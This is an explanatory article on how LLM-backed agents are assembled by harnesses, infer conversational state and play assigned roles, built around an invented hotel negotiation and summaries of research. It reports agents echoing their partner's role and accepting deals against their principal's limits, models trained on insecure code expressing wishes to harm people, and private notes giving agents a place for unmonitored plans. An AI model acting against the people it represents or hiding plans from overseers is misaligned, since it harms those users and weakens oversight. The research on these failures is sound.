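# Role-playing and state inference in LLM-backed agents

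## What an LLM-backed agent sees of a conversation

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text from the text before it. An LLM-backed agent is an LLM placed in software that passes it messages and acts on its replies. These agents answer customers, search databases, write code and negotiate prices. The developer usually assigns the agent a role with its own interests, duties and limits, such as a hotel's booking clerk or a traveller's representative. The agent then exchanges messages with a person or another agent, and its replies have to suit both the role and the point the conversation has reached.

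To play its role in a conversation, an LLM-backed agent needs to know who is speaking, what each party knows and wants, and what they have already settled. The model has to infer these facts from text, which often includes less than an onlooker would expect and has labels that don't mean what they seem to.

### From messages to one reply

An LLM works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes the model as a conditional probability distribution, P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), where w₁ … wₙ is the text so far and wₙ₊₁ is the next token. To produce a reply, a program draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the end of the text, and repeats this with the longer text until the reply is complete. The model's context is all the text it receives before it starts a reply.

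Something has to put the context together, and that is the harness, the software around the model that assembles its input, runs its tools and passes on its messages. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, define an agent of this kind as simply the LLM plus the harness. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, gives a detailed account of one harness, which runs OpenAI's coding agent Codex. In Bolin's example a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README, the file that introduces the project. The work then goes like this:

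1. The harness and OpenAI's server assemble the context. First come a system message, descriptions of the available tools and the agent's instructions, then notes on permissions and on the folder the agent is working in, and last the user's request.
2. The model predicts a continuation. Here it is a tool call, a command to print the README.
3. The harness runs the command and appends both the call and its output to the context.
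4. The model runs again on the longer context. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the model produces a message for the user, in this case that the diagram is in place.
5. The user answers that the diagram lacks a bike shed. The harness appends the agent's message and the complaint, and sends the whole history back to the model.

The system prompt is the set of instructions at the start of a context, and it usually includes the agent's role. Each passage in the context also carries a role tag, which shows whether it comes from the system, the user, the model (tagged "assistant") or a tool. The harness handles these passages as separate items, but the model receives a single sequence of tokens. *Chat templates*, a guide from the model-hosting company Hugging Face, explains that a template joins the messages and uses special tokens as markers to show where each one begins and ends and who it is from.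 The template usually ends with the marker that opens the assistant's turn, because without it the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. Developers also have to use the markers a model learned in training. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B derive from the same base model but use different markers, and either performs far worse with the wrong ones.

A role tag is closer to the name of a channel than the name of a speaker. For example, the Codex harness, not the user, writes a message under the user tag that gives the current folder and the type of command line. Google Cloud's *Role*, a reference page for data agents, defines "user" as communication from the client to the server, where the client could be a person or another company's software, and "agent" as communication from the server to the client.

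A message's role tag also indicates how much authority it has. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) ranks the roles for resolving conflicting instructions, from highest to lowest priority: system, developer, user, assistant, tool. A message tagged as user therefore has some authority over the agent's behavior, whoever wrote it.

### What lasts from one turn to the next

Van Duijn and colleagues write the model as a function, f(p) → a, which takes a prompt and returns an answer. Its parameters stay the same between calls, so the next prompt has to include anything the model needs from the previous exchange. Bolin explains that Codex therefore includes the full history in every request. An agent appears to remember the start of a conversation because the harness sends it again.

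Text stays available to the model only while it fits in the context window. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a guide for developers who use Claude models, gives the limit as one million tokens for recent models and 200,000 for others. The system prompt, tool descriptions, messages, tool results and the new reply all count towards it. Accuracy and recall can fall as the context grows, even before it reaches the limit, an effect Anthropic calls context rot.

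When a conversation gets too long, many harnesses compact it by replacing earlier passages with something shorter. In an early version of Codex, the model wrote a summary as the replacement; the current version uses a list that includes an encrypted item. Either way, the agent then works from the replacement. If the summary of a hotel booking keeps the price but omits the guest's unanswered request for free cancellation, the agent has no record that the request is still open.

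Saved memory is text that the harness stores outside the context and inserts when it seems useful, sometimes in a new conversation weeks later. *Role-Playing Agents Driven by Large Language Models* (Wang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) describes a method called CHARMAP, which divides a fictional character's past into chunks of text, selects those relevant to the current scene and adds them to the model's input. Once inserted, saved memory works like any other passage in the context. If the harness picks the wrong chunk, the model can't use the information in the right one.

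Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they reply, and the other party normally doesn't receive it. Whether the model gets it back on the next turn depends on the model and the harness. OpenAI tells developers using its gpt-oss models to remove the reasoning from past turns. Anthropic keeps it by default on newer models, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and its successors, and removes it on older ones.

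A model can also lose its earlier reasoning by accident. Developers who call Claude from their own software send the earlier reasoning back in encrypted form with each request. According to a support notice from Anthropic, requests from affected accounts now fail if the developer has changed the text before a piece of reasoning. The developer can continue by discarding the reasoning, but the model then works without it.

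Whether the harness keeps an agent's reasoning between turns matters for any agent that bargains. An agent might plan in its reasoning to open at €115 and rise in small steps. If the harness keeps the reasoning, the model can follow that plan on the next turn. If not, only the opening offer of €115 remains, and the model may construct a quite different plan from it.

### Why the default voice is an assistant's

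A model that has been through only its first, broad training, known as a base model, will continue any kind of text. In 2023 Shanahan and colleagues could describe how to turn one into a dialogue agent with little more than a script: a preamble that sets the scene and describes the agent's part, some sample lines with a name before each, and then the user's words. The likeliest continuation is a line that suits the character. Companies were already going further and fine-tuning their models towards a friendly, helpful and polite persona. (A persona is the character a model's replies express, whether or not anyone assigned it.)

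In this further training, called post-training, developers train the model on conversations in a chat format and reward it for good answers and successful use of tools. The replies it learns to give appear under the assistant tag, so the assistant becomes its default persona. A system prompt can assign a different role, but the model still tends toward the assistant persona. OpenAI notes that the gpt-oss models have a personality similar to that of the models in ChatGPT because the company trained both with similar methods.

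Despite this habit, a model can also write the user's side of a conversation. *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (2026) has post-trained models write under the user tag, to test whether they can produce a plausible reaction to an assistant's answer. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) instead instructs models to write as the user, and prints the results next to what real people wrote. In one log, a person who had just learned the assistant's name and origin asked whether it knew llama.cpp, a program for running language models. A post-trained Mistral model produced a polite but generic message, "Nice to meet you, Assistant. What can you do?" This example does not show that post-training is to blame, since the base version's guess, "What can you teach me?", was no closer to what the person wrote.

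When two agents talk, each usually receives the other's messages under the user tag, which is the simplest arrangement. *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney et al., 2025) points out that developers have trained models to treat users in a particular way, and that some models become too agreeable with them. This does limited harm for a hotel's agent, because its role is to serve whoever writes under that tag. It is worse for a customer's agent, whose role is to be served and to refuse a poor offer, because its training favours helping the party it is supposed to bargain with. One result is echoing, in which an agent takes on its partner's role.

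### A room at the Linden Hotel

In an invented example, Ms Novak needs a hotel room for the night of Friday 12 March, and her agent writes to the Linden Hotel's agent. Ms Novak will pay up to €140 with breakfast, and she needs free cancellation because her meeting may move. The hotel lists the room at €155 but would accept €125.

The set-up follows an experiment in *Echoing*, by Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) at the software company Salesforce. They gave a customer's agent and a hotel's agent separate instructions, tools and scoring rules, told them not to reveal the scoring rules, and let them interact only through messages. Real systems can work the same way. Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, an open standard for communication between agents from different makers, lets agents cooperate without access to each other's internal state.

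After one message from each side, the two contexts contain the following, in order from top to bottom.

| Text | Tag for the customer's agent | Tag for the hotel's agent |
|---|---|---|
| You represent Ms Novak. Book a double room for Friday 12 March, with breakfast and free cancellation. Pay at most €140. Do not reveal this limit. | system | (absent) |
| You take bookings for the Linden Hotel. A double with breakfast costs €155. You may go down to €125. Do not reveal this. | (absent) | system |
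| Contact the hotel and begin. | user | (absent) |
| Hello, do you have a double with breakfast for Friday 12 March? | assistant | user |
| Inventory for 12 March: one double free. | (absent) | tool |
| Yes, we have one double left, at €155 with breakfast. Shall I book it? | user | assistant |

The offer in the last row is the same sentence in both contexts, but the customer's agent receives it as user text and the hotel's agent as its own earlier reply. *SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026) expresses this relabelling as a formula. The harness stores the conversation once, as pairs (sₖ, cₖ) of speaker and content. Before it passes the history to an agent, it applies a function φ that relabels the speakers and leaves the words and their order unchanged. With C for the customer's agent and H for the hotel's, φ_C(C) = SELF and φ_C(H) = PARTNER, while φ_H(H) = SELF and φ_H(C) = PARTNER.

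The customer's agent also sees both the hotel's offer and an opener written by the harness, "Contact the hotel and begin," under the user tag. Harnesses add such openers because some providers reject a history that starts with an assistant message. Davidson and colleagues caution that nobody knows exactly how these openers affect what follows.

Any price from €125 to €140 would satisfy both agents' price instructions. This is clear from the table, but neither agent can tell. The hotel's agent sees no sign of the €140 limit or the need to cancel, and it cannot tell whether a person or a program is writing. The customer's agent has only the hotel's statement that one double remains, not the inventory record. Anyone who judges such a conversation from the full record has to disregard information that the agent being judged never received.

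### Three uses of role-play

Developers assign roles for different purposes, and what counts as playing a role well changes with the purpose.

The most popular use is probably entertainment and companionship, where the agent plays a fictional, historical or user-made character. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate of more than 25 million monthly users for one such service, Character.AI. To perform well, the agent has to stay in character, keeping the character's manner and not showing knowledge the character would lack.

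In a team of agents, a role is a job. The harness may call the same model several times with different prompts, once to propose a solution and once to evaluate it, as van Duijn and colleagues describe. Team members generally share a goal, and often a coordinator and a common record. If the Linden ran a second agent to check payments, that agent would be a colleague of the booking agent, but Ms Novak's agent would not be. An agent's style hardly matters in a job as long as it does the work correctly and keeps to its own part.

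An agent can also stand in for a real person, in two quite different ways. One is as a user simulator, which imitates a person, usually to test another agent. The simulator in *ToolTurns* (2026) makes three requests per conversation and, like a customer, sees only the tested agent's replies, not its tool calls or their results. Luo and Laban build their simulated clients from randomly drawn traits such as age, occupation and mood, and use a second model to reject implausible combinations, such as an 18-year-old student planning a retirement pension. A simulator is judged by how closely it resembles the people it replaces, including their impatience and mistakes.

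Ms Novak's agent has the other task, which is to represent her. If she tends to accept the first price she hears, a good simulation of her would take the room at €155, but a good representative would hold out for €140 or less and ask about cancellation before agreeing to anything.

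## What it means to infer the state of a conversation

Ms Novak's agent has an offer of €155 in its context and has to reply. The right reply depends on facts the text doesn't state, such as whether €155 is the final price, whether the hotel knows that the guest's meeting may move, and whether anyone has agreed to anything yet. The conversational state is everything that determines a fitting next move, including facts like these. Philosophers and psychologists worked out what belongs to it long before language models existed, and most of what they said about people also applies to agents.

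### The score of a conversation

The philosopher David Lewis (1979) compared a conversation to a baseball game in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*. At any stage the game has a score, which Lewis defines as seven numbers: each team's runs, the half, the inning, the strikes, the balls and the outs. The score changes by rules as the players act, and it determines which play is correct. For example, a batter may walk to first base after four balls but not after three. A conversation also has a score, but its parts are things such as what the speakers take for granted and which actions are permissible, not numbers.

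Conversation differs from baseball in one way that can get agents into trouble. A batter who walks after three balls breaks the rules, and walking doesn't give him a fourth ball. But when a speaker takes for granted something that nobody has established, the assumption usually becomes part of the score unless someone objects. Lewis calls this accommodation. Suppose the Linden's agent writes, "Since your dates are fixed, I can offer our advance rate." Ms Novak's dates are not fixed. If her agent replies only about the rate, the conversation continues as if they were.

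Lewis describes a similar rule for permission, but it works only for a speaker with authority. Ms Novak can raise her agent's limit from €140 to €160 just by writing that it may pay €160, but the hotel can't raise it by writing the same words. The hotel's messages arrive under the user tag, which gives them some authority, so the agent has to work out from the rest of the context whose permission counts.

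Common ground is the part of the score that the parties share. Stalnaker (2002) uses the term for the background information that participants in a conversation presume they have in common. He traces the term to the philosopher Paul Grice, whose lectures date to 1967 according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics*. An earlier definition by Stalnaker, quoted in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, describes common ground as what a speaker treats as the participants' "common knowledge or mutual knowledge". Participants can treat a statement as true for the sake of an argument or a story without believing it. In the same way, two agents can negotiate a test booking for a guest who doesn't exist.

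What a speaker says enters the common ground only when there is evidence that the listener has understood it. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) discusses a recorded exchange in which Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. Barbara says "have a car?", Alan says "yeah", and she then answers no. Alan uttered his question at the start, but he didn't succeed in asking it until Barbara had understood it. Clark and Brennan therefore divide a contribution into a presentation, in which one person says something, and an acceptance, in which the other gives evidence of having understood it well enough for the purpose. That evidence can be a nod, an "uh huh", continued attention or a next turn that fits.

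Agents that exchange only text can't see each other nod, so they rely mostly on a fitting next turn as evidence of understanding. Acceptance in this sense does not imply consent. If Ms Novak's agent answers the offer of €155 by asking for €120, it shows that it understood the offer and declines it in the same message. A statement has consequences even before the other side responds. *Scorekeeping* (2018) models an assertion as both a proposal to add information to the common ground and a commitment by the speaker. Once the Linden's agent writes that one double is left, it is committed to that claim, whether or not the customer's agent believes it.

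For an agent, the state has five parts that matter in practice.

| Part of the state | What it covers | At the Linden, after the hotel's first offer |
|---|---|---|
| Roles | Who speaks for whom, with what interests and limits | One agent buys for Ms Novak, the other sells for the hotel |
| Access to information | What each party has seen or heard | Only the buyer's side has the €140 limit; only the hotel's side has the €125 floor and the inventory record |
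| Requests | What someone has asked for, and whether it is still open | The hotel has answered the question about a room; nobody has raised cancellation |
| Agreements | What both parties have accepted | None, since €155 is only an offer |
| Frame | Whether the scene is real, fictional or a test | Apparently a real booking, though neither context proves it |

The frame is easy to overlook because people seldom have to ask about it, but it changes how the agent should act on the other parts of the state. For example, an agent playing a hotel clerk in a story may invent a vacant room, but one selling real rooms has to check the inventory.

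Lewis also said that the score is whatever the participants' "mental scoreboards" register. He declined to say what these scoreboards are, except that something in people's heads has to change with the conversation in the way the rules describe. With a language model, researchers can look for the scoreboard inside the network.

### Predicting the next word from a guess about the state

Suppose there is a set of possible states s, for instance "the next line belongs to a customer" and "the next line belongs to a seller". If c is the context and w the next word, then

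P(w | c) = Σₛ P(s | c) · P(w | s, c).

The probability of the next word is a sum over the possible states of the conversation. Each state contributes the probability that the word would have if that state were the true one, weighted by how probable the state is given the context. This is an identity of probability theory, so it can describe a model's predictions whether or not the network computes this sum. An ideal predictor would assign probabilities to several readings of the conversation and update them as text comes in.

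A toy example with invented numbers shows how the inference can shift. The system prompt describes Ms Novak's agent as a customer, so the model initially assigns a 90% probability to the agent being a customer and 10% to it being a seller. But the agent replies in an assistant's obliging tone, and each new message is twice as likely to come from a seller as from a customer. Each message therefore doubles the odds of seller to customer, from 1 to 9 at the start to 2 to 9, 4 to 9, 8 to 9 and 16 to 9. The probability that the agent is a seller rises from 10% to 18% after one message, 31% after two, 47% after three and 64% after four.

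The probability of each next word depends on how much weight the model gives to each reading. Suppose a seller would open the next reply with "Certainly" 50% of the time and a customer 5% of the time. At the start, "Certainly" has a probability of 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 10%. After four messages, it is 0.36 × 0.05 + 0.64 × 0.5, or about 34%. If the model then writes "Certainly", that word becomes part of the context and adds further evidence for the seller. A firmer system prompt only delays this shift. If the customer reading starts at 99%, the seller reading still passes 50% at the seventh message.

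A real model is more complicated. Messages are not independent evidence, since a fourth polite reply adds little to the first three, and training may lead a model to treat its system prompt as conclusive. Still, the arithmetic shows how an agent could lose its role without any single message causing it, and Shekkizhar and colleagues found agents that took on their partner's role.

### Evidence that models infer who is writing

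Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that a network trained only to predict text comes to represent something about the people who wrote it because prediction requires it. Writers' beliefs and desires lead them to form an intention to communicate something, and that intention produces the words. The model gets only the words. But someone who has just cited the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient probably has other unusual beliefs, and a model that can infer them will predict the rest of the document better.

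Andreas claims that models sometimes infer approximate and partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of a text's author and of people mentioned in it. Andreas also claims that these representations affect what the model writes next, much as a person's intentions affect what the person says.

Andreas illustrates both with an artificial encyclopedia. Some of its authors believe one set of propositions, A, some believe another set, B, and some believe both, even where they contradict each other. Andreas generated 10,000 short articles, each by a single author whose type he left unmarked, and trained a small neural network on them. The network's output as a whole was as contradictory as the encyclopedia, but 31% of the articles it produced were consistent with an A author, 33% with a B author, and the rest only with an author who believed both sets. A simple classifier identified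 the author's type with 98% accuracy from the network's internal activity at the fifth of ten propositions. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for A authors, it produced A-type text 89% of the time.

That last step matters most because it shows that the network used the information as well as containing it. Andreas cites a similar result from earlier work on real text, where a network trained on 82 million Amazon reviews developed a single unit that tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. By fixing that unit high or low, the researchers could make the network write praise or complaints. Andreas acknowledges that the models of 2022 often contradicted themselves. One wrote that the narrator had never eaten grilled cheese before her mother died, and then that her mother always made it for her as a child. He also notes that the author a model simulates takes shape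 word by word, partly through the model's own random choices, rather than being fixed at the start.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) tested a more exact prediction on transformers, the type of network behind current LLMs. The data came from hidden Markov models, simple machines that move between hidden states and emit a symbol at each move. One example emits a 0, then a 1, then either at random, and repeats. An observer who starts partway through doesn't know where in the cycle the machine is. Two 0s in a row show its position, because only a random 0 followed by the fixed 0 can produce them, so the next symbol must be a 1.

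An ideal observer keeps a list η of probabilities, one for each hidden state, and updates it on seeing a symbol x by the rule

η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**).

Here T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table of the probabilities of emitting x while moving from one state to another, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one. The customer and seller example above uses the same calculation, with a hidden state that never changes.

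With three hidden states, every possible η is a point in a triangle, and for one of the machines that Shai and colleagues used, the points form a fractal. They trained a small transformer on that machine's output and recorded its final internal activity, a set of 64 numbers, after each symbol. A linear map from those numbers to the correct beliefs reproduced the fractal. The map also worked on the 80% of the data that they had not used to fit it. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the pattern collapsed to a point.

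A second machine provided a harder test, because several of its 36 belief states give the same prediction for the next symbol and differ only in their predictions for later ones. The transformer still represented these states differently. Distances between its internal representations closely matched distances between the correct beliefs (R² = 0.95) but poorly matched distances between next-symbol predictions (R² = 0.31). An agent needs to make similar distinctions, since whether a guest wants free cancellation may not affect the greeting but may matter a great deal four messages later.

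None of this establishes that a large model tracks the state of a negotiation. Shai and colleagues trained each network only on the output of a hidden machine they had built, so they knew its few states, whereas nobody can list the states behind ordinary human text. A map of this kind also shows only that the network contains the information, not that it uses the information to reply. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still calls it an open question whether large models have such representations. It searched Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, and found 13 groups of internal features with roughly the right shape. Position within the shape predicted more than the best single feature did in only a few of these groups, and the paper calls this preliminary evidence.

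Research has since moved closer to real conditions. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) presents what it calls a more realistic test, and *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) reports belief geometry in large models. But a variable planted by a researcher is much simpler than the question of what two parties have agreed.

### A secret the agent never chose

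An LLM-backed agent can appear to have decided something when it hasn't. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of 20 questions, in which one player thinks of an object and the other tries to identify it by asking yes-or-no questions. If a user tells a dialogue agent to think of an object without naming it, the agent doesn't pick one. It answers each question in a way that fits its earlier answers, which narrows the range of possible objects. The agent chooses one only when the user gives up and asks what the object was.

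Users can check this by regenerating the agent's last reply. The agent will sometimes name a different object that is equally consistent with all its answers, which could not happen if it had settled on one at the start. Shanahan and colleagues think roles work the same way: the agent keeps open a range of characters that fit the conversation so far, and never commits to exactly one.

*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Parviz and colleagues, 2026) proves this observation. In Hangman, the host chooses a secret word and the other player guesses letters. Suppose the host's reply yₜ depends only on the public conversation, so that yₜ ~ π(· | Hₜ₋₁, xₜ), where Hₜ₋₁ is the conversation so far and xₜ is the latest guess. If the board reads _ A _ E and the player guesses M, the word could still be GAME or LAKE. The host has to fill in the M if the word is GAME and reject it if the word is LAKE.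 But the public conversation is the same in both cases, so the host's probabilities for each reply are also the same and can't be right for both words, even if the host chooses at random. Such an agent can't guarantee that it will both keep the word secret and answer consistently with it.

The proof assumes that the secret could have been either word. A host that always chose GAME could answer correctly from the public text alone. Shanahan and colleagues had pointed out in a footnote that the agent could write the object in a hidden monologue or put it in the visible dialogue in encoded form. The proof therefore excludes only an agent that makes a fresh choice, records it nowhere and still keeps to it.

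Ms Novak's negotiating agent can rely on her limit of €140 because it is in the system prompt. The agent's own plan to open at €115 and rise in small steps may be lost because, like the secret word, it isn't written down.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, measured how often a model's secret choice changes. They gave a model ten numbers, or ten things such as animals, and told it to pick one secretly and answer another model's yes-or-no questions. After every turn, they copied the conversation into a separate branch and asked there which item the model had picked, which kept the question out of the game. GPT-4o changed its answer from the previous turn on 43% of turns with numbers and 23% with things, and did so at least once in every game. The lowest rate among the models they tested was 11%. In most cases they had turned off random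 sampling, so chance in the wording can't explain the switches in those cases.

Luo and colleagues describe this as drift away from an original target. The results fit Shanahan's account at least as well. On that account, the model never had an original target and gave a new answer each time to a slightly longer text. Models that reason before replying did no better overall. When the target was a number, DeepSeek-v3.1 switched on 38% of turns without reasoning and 54% with it, although reasoning made it contradict itself less often in its public answers. Training helped somewhat. When Luo and colleagues penalised a smaller model for departing from its first answer, its switching rate fell from 37% to 14%, but it still switched at least once in 95% of games. These models date from 2024 and 2025. Newer ones are far more capable, but with the same context they would also have no record of a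 choice.

Baldelli and colleagues also tested giving the agent somewhere to write, which should solve the problem. They let each agent play four turns and then split the conversation into branches. In one branch they asked for the secret, and in the others they asked whether it was a particular candidate. All five candidates fitted the game so far. An agent passed if it had not already given the secret away, confirmed the word it revealed in the first branch and rejected the other candidates. In a second game the agent played a patient with a hidden illness. The table gives the lowest and highest pass rates among four open models, with 50 games for each.

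| What the agent could draw on | Hangman | Hidden illness |
|---|---|---|
| The public conversation only | 2–12% | 2–26% |
| One of four existing memory systems | 0–14% | 0–50% |
| Its own reasoning from earlier turns | 82–98% | 16–82% |
| Private notes, rewritten on every turn | 76–100% | 18–96% |
| Private notes, rewritten when the model chose to | 12–78% | 14–50% |

The existing memory systems did badly because they store and retrieve what the parties have said, and the secret was never said. Agents did better at Hangman with hidden notes or reasoning, as the proof implies, but these didn't guarantee success. Agents that decided when to take notes did worse than those whose harness forced an update every turn. Qwen3-32B stayed at 20% or below in the illness game with any kind of notes, largely because it tended to tell the player which illness it had.

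Even where the harness keeps the model's reasoning between turns, notes use fewer tokens. In the tests by Baldelli and colleagues, they usually took fewer than 100, about a tenth as many as the accumulated reasoning. But notes also give the agent a place for plans that the user can't see, and that no one else can see unless the operator monitors it.

### What is playing the role

Shanahan and colleagues argue that beneath the range of characters an agent keeps open there is only more role-play, or "role-play all the way down". In their view, a model can play someone with beliefs and goals but has none of its own, and a user who provokes an assistant into making threats has brought out another character rather than the model's real voice. They were writing in 2023, chiefly about base models.

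Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, start from the same idea and ask what post-training adds. In their view, a model learns in pre-training to simulate a huge number of characters, and post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. The developer can largely predict the product's behavior from the Assistant's traits, as a reader predicts what a character in a novel will do. Both accounts attribute beliefs and goals to the character, not the network. But Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, emphasize how far training has narrowed the choice of character, whereas Shanahan and colleagues stress how open it remains.

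Some of the best evidence that Marks and colleagues cite comes from a surprising side effect of training. Models trained to write insecure code that the user didn't ask for start expressing a wish to harm people in conversations unrelated to code, which researchers call emergent misalignment. This makes sense if training leads the model to infer what sort of character would write such code, since someone who slips security holes into a client's program is probably malicious in other ways. When the researchers changed the training prompts to ask openly for insecure code, the effect went away, presumably because complying with a request isn't evidence of malice. Marks and colleagues also cite work that located a direction in models' internal activity corresponding to the Assistant and found the same direction in the base models, where it was associated with helpful, professional humans.

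Marks and colleagues say they don't know how complete the account is. At one extreme, the network might have its own aims and use the Assistant only as a mask. At the other, it might resemble an operating system that runs the character and has no aims. In between, post-training might have built a simple mechanism that switches among characters to serve a goal that no single character has, such as keeping the user engaged. Another character might also play the Assistant, as an actor does, faithfully or not. They expect that much heavier post-training could make the account less accurate, although they hadn't noticed this happening during 2025, when post-training grew considerably.

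In an experiment that illustrates the difficulty, Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which the user promises to flip a coin and assign a harmless task for heads and a seriously harmful one for tails. The model had to continue the user's text, including the result of the flip. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, while the base model was typically near even across many variants of the test. The Assistant's preferences apparently affected the outcome even though the model was writing the user's words. Marks and colleagues don't think the finding decides between the views. Still, it is a warning for anyone who assigns roles, because a model that writes a customer's lines may give the customer some of the Assistant's preferences.

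### Whether a model playing Darwin represents his claims as true

A role might also change what the model treats as fact. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) examined this with historical figures, because it is fairly clear what they believed and which of their beliefs were wrong. Darwin, for example, would have accepted the false claim that light travels through a substance called the luminiferous aether, but rejected the equally false claim that the Sun orbits the Earth. The study compared 120 false statements of either kind for each of 15 characters.

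They assigned the characters to Llama 3.3 70B in several ways, from a system prompt to different kinds of further training, and measured the effect on the model's behavior and internal activity. To test behavior, they had the model assert one of the character's false beliefs and then asked, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." To examine internal activity, they used a truth probe, a simple classifier trained on that activity to separate true statements from false ones. They scaled the probe so that the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1.

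With only a system prompt, the model answered every question about its identity in character. Yet after training on 300 sample answers per character, it defended the character's false beliefs only 14% of the time, compared with 65% for true claims from the period. It often backed down without leaving the role. In an exchange that Sturgeon and colleagues reproduce, Darwin asserts that the aether fills all of space and, when challenged, admits that he is no physicist and should not have spoken with such certainty. The probe's scores were consistent with this behavior. Training raised the false beliefs' score by only 0.05, to 0.43, while true statements from the period scored 0.86.

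The role still had some effect, however. Under every method, beliefs the character would have held scored higher, relative to their starting scores, than comparable falsehoods the character would have rejected. The model also defended the character's beliefs more often, 14% of the time compared with 0.5% for the other falsehoods.

It is debatable what a truth probe measures. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that it may respond to how coherent or likely a statement sounds, and they use "belief" only as shorthand for the probe's score combined with how the model behaves when challenged. These two measures weakly support each other, since the model defended about 7% of the statements with low probe scores and 27% of those with high scores.

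More intensive training had a different effect. A model trained on a written description of the character's outlook, and then on the character's reflections on itself, defended the false beliefs 62% of the time, and the probe scores for those beliefs rose by 0.12. In models with emergent misalignment, the scores for falsehoods about historical atrocities rose by 0.28, although nobody had trained the models on history. A developer who assigns a role in a system prompt can therefore expect it to change what the agent says much more than what the model represents as true, but can't assume the same of a character trained into the model.

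## Giving an agent a role and keeping it there

### What a role description can specify

Ms Novak's agent gets its role from four short sentences in its system prompt. They identify it as her representative and set out its duties in booking the room and its limits, such as the €140 ceiling, but they are vague about her interests. If the hotel can offer breakfast or free cancellation but not both, the agent will have to guess which to choose.

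Shekkizhar and colleagues covered all four parts in the prompts for their echoing experiment. In the hotel scenario, the customer's agent had to book one night with Wi-Fi, and preferably a king-size bed, on a budget of $150. A private scoring rule set out the customer's interests: one point for each dollar below $150, minus one for each dollar above it, 5 points for Wi-Fi, and 3 for each extra such as breakfast or late checkout. The hotel's agent earned 10 points for making a booking and a tenth of a point for each dollar of profit.

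A rule like this weakens the price limit. An agent that pays $152 for a room with breakfast loses two points and gains three, so it scores higher than it would with a $150 room without breakfast. Some customers would be happy with that trade, but a developer who wants a firm limit has to say in the prompt that no extra justifies exceeding it.

Shekkizhar and colleagues also tested three versions of the statement of identity at the top of the prompt, each more explicit than the last.

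| Version | What it adds | From the hotel customer's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | The name of the role | "You are a customer agent" |
| Behavioral | A situation and an aim | "evaluating options to find the best value within your constraints" |
| Identity boundary | Whose interests the agent does not serve | "not responsible for the hotel's business success, revenue, or occupancy goals" |

They regard the minimal version as the usual style in current systems. It is also ambiguous, since a "customer agent" could be someone who serves customers. The rest of the prompt, which was the same in all three versions, adds to the ambiguity by mentioning a commission and "flexibility in pricing and room assignments", which a hotel clerk might have but a guest would not. The identity boundary version rules out that reading, so comparing it with the others gives some idea of how much echoing comes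 from unclear prompts.

### When the customer's agent talks like the hotel

Suppose the Linden's agent offers the room at €155 with breakfast, and Ms Novak's agent replies, "Certainly, I can hold that room for you at €155. Shall I go ahead and confirm it?" The hotel's agent agrees and makes the booking. Both systems would record a completed booking, but Ms Novak would have to pay €15 more than her limit, and she might lose the whole sum if her meeting moves, because her agent never asked about cancellation.

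Something very similar happened in the experiment. GPT-4o, playing the hotel, offered to add late checkout for $20, which would bring the price to $160. Gemini 2.5 Flash, playing the customer's agent, replied "I've saved that offer for you", listed what the other party would be getting and asked whether it could help with anything else. The hotel's agent then confirmed the booking. Under the scoring rule above, the extra $20 lowered the customer's score by 20 points, while late checkout added only 3. In another conversation, a buyer's agent running on OpenAI's o3 was trying to buy battery cells. When the seller couldn't find them in its catalogue, the buyer's agent formally offered to supply 100,000 of them itself, at $3.20 each.

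Some echoing is harmless. Gemini 2.5 Pro got a customer a room for $140, with breakfast and late checkout. The agent wrote "We look forward to welcoming you" only after the hotel had confirmed the booking, so the customer lost nothing. This still counts as echoing, as the $160 booking does. An echoing rate therefore measures how often agents slip out of their roles, including slips that cost no one money.

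### How often agents echo each other

Shekkizhar and colleagues paired 22 versions of the customer's agent with three versions of the seller's, for a total of 66 configurations. The customer's agents ran on models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, some at several levels of reasoning. The sellers ran on GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agents booked hotel rooms, bought cars and negotiated supply contracts in more than 2,500 conversations, with a limit of about 12 turns per agent. GPT-4o judged whether either agent in each conversation had adopted the other's language, perspective or objectives. Its judgments matched those of human reviewers on 91% of a sample of 150 conversations, although LLM judges make errors.

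Average echoing rates ranged from 5% to 70%, depending on the customer's model and the kind of deal. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest rates, at 64% to 73% in every domain. GPT-5 stayed between 2% and 10%, and GPT-4.1 between 5% and 13%. With GPT-4o as the buyer's agent, echoing occurred in 58% of car sales but only 17% of supply negotiations, so testing it on supply contracts alone would have greatly understated how often it echoes when buying cars. Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B echoed in 11.5% of conversations, less than many much larger models.

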